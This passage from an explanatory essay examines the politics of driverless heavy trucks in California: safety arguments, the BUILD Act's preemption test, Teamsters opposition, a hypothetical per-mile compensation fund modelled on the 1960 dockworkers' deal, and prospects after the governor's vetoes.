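Part of the reason is political, since everyone who drives on a highway has an interest in truck safety, while only a few hundred thousand people earn their living from long-haul driving. Safety also brings in allies who have no stake in truckers' wages, such as the highway safety groups that backed AB 316. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, argued that nobody would trust a plane without a pilot, according to 404 Media.

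The law also gives opponents who care most about jobs good reason to write their bills about safety. The DMV set its original weight limit for safety, and under the test in the BUILD Act, FMCSA could override a stricter state rule that had no safety benefit. A state that required a driver only to save jobs would risk having its rule overridden. It would have a much better defence if it had evidence that a person in the cab prevents crashes.

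Developers reply that their trucks will save lives because a computer doesn't get tired, drunk or distracted. That is plausible, but their evidence for heavy trucks is thin. AVIA told Congress in a letter that its members had driven more than 360 million autonomous miles on American public roads, but that total includes robotaxis, which are much lighter and mostly drive on city streets. Aurora's driverless miles are about 0.1 percent of that total.

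Neither side can yet prove its case on fatal crashes. This favours opponents for now, because a regulator can reasonably ask for more evidence before removing the driver. If the trucks run for several years with fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, developers will have the stronger safety case, and opponents will have to defend human drivers on jobs alone. A bad crash would strengthen the opponents' case. The DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The suspension came a few weeks after Newsom's first veto.

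### Compensation instead of a ban

Few people are asking for payments to drivers who lose work. The BUILD Act would support training for drivers, mechanics and others affected by new truck technology, and Newsom mentioned worker protections when he vetoed AB 2286. D'Agostino's study in California also favoured retraining. Benjamin Fong wants drivers to get a share of the savings, but through union contracts. The Teamsters' main demand in California is still that trucks have a human in the cab.

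*Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls that demand a break with the union's past. Hoffa's handling of sleeper cabs gives this claim some support. But he had a national contract to bargain over, and the truckload carriers most likely to buy driverless trucks have no contract with the Teamsters.

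In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted machinery on the docks, and in return employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages. Trucking has no single group of employers that could sign a similar deal, so raising the money would require a law.

Suppose Congress charged driverless trucks 10 cents a mile, a charge invented for this example. If Aurora reached its goal of 30,000 trucks and each ran 200,000 miles a year, the charge would raise $600 million a year, or $10,000 for each of the 60,000 drivers whose work the trucks would do. The charge would take less than a third of the 35 cents a mile that a carrier might save in the earlier example, so many carriers would still buy the trucks.

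Deciding who should get the money would be harder than raising it. If carriers reduce their workforces mostly by not hiring, few people could show that a driverless truck had taken their job. A fund could pay older drivers to retire early, as the dockworkers' fund did, leaving more of the remaining work for younger drivers. But that wouldn't help people who never got into trucking, or a small town that lost a driver's wages. Campaigning for compensation would also mean admitting that the trucks were coming, which a union still trying to stop them has little reason to do.

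### How weak the opposition has been

Opponents of driverless trucks in California had strong support in the legislature. The Teamsters persuaded nine-tenths of its members, which hardly any other group of workers facing automation has done in any state, even though the union represents only a small share of the country's truckers. Unions also helped prolong the state's ban. California kept heavy self-driving vehicles off its roads partly because unions had long objected to them, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

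The practical gain was smaller. If driverless freight begins in California in late 2027, the state will be about two and a half years behind Texas, and some of that gap comes from the DMV's caution. Drivers elsewhere gained almost nothing, because developers went to states that wanted them. California ended up following the rest of the country on driverless trucks, not leading it as Dougherty had expected.

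Truckers could still win despite the two vetoes. The same governor vetoed both bills, and his successor, Becerra, has promised to take the other side. If Becerra keeps that promise, the country's most populous state could have a human-operator law by 2028. Developers would then have a much stronger reason to push Congress for the preemption that Vince Fong first proposed. To stop it, opponents would need support from House Democrats, and all but one of the Democrats who voted on the BUILD Act in the transportation committee backed the bill.
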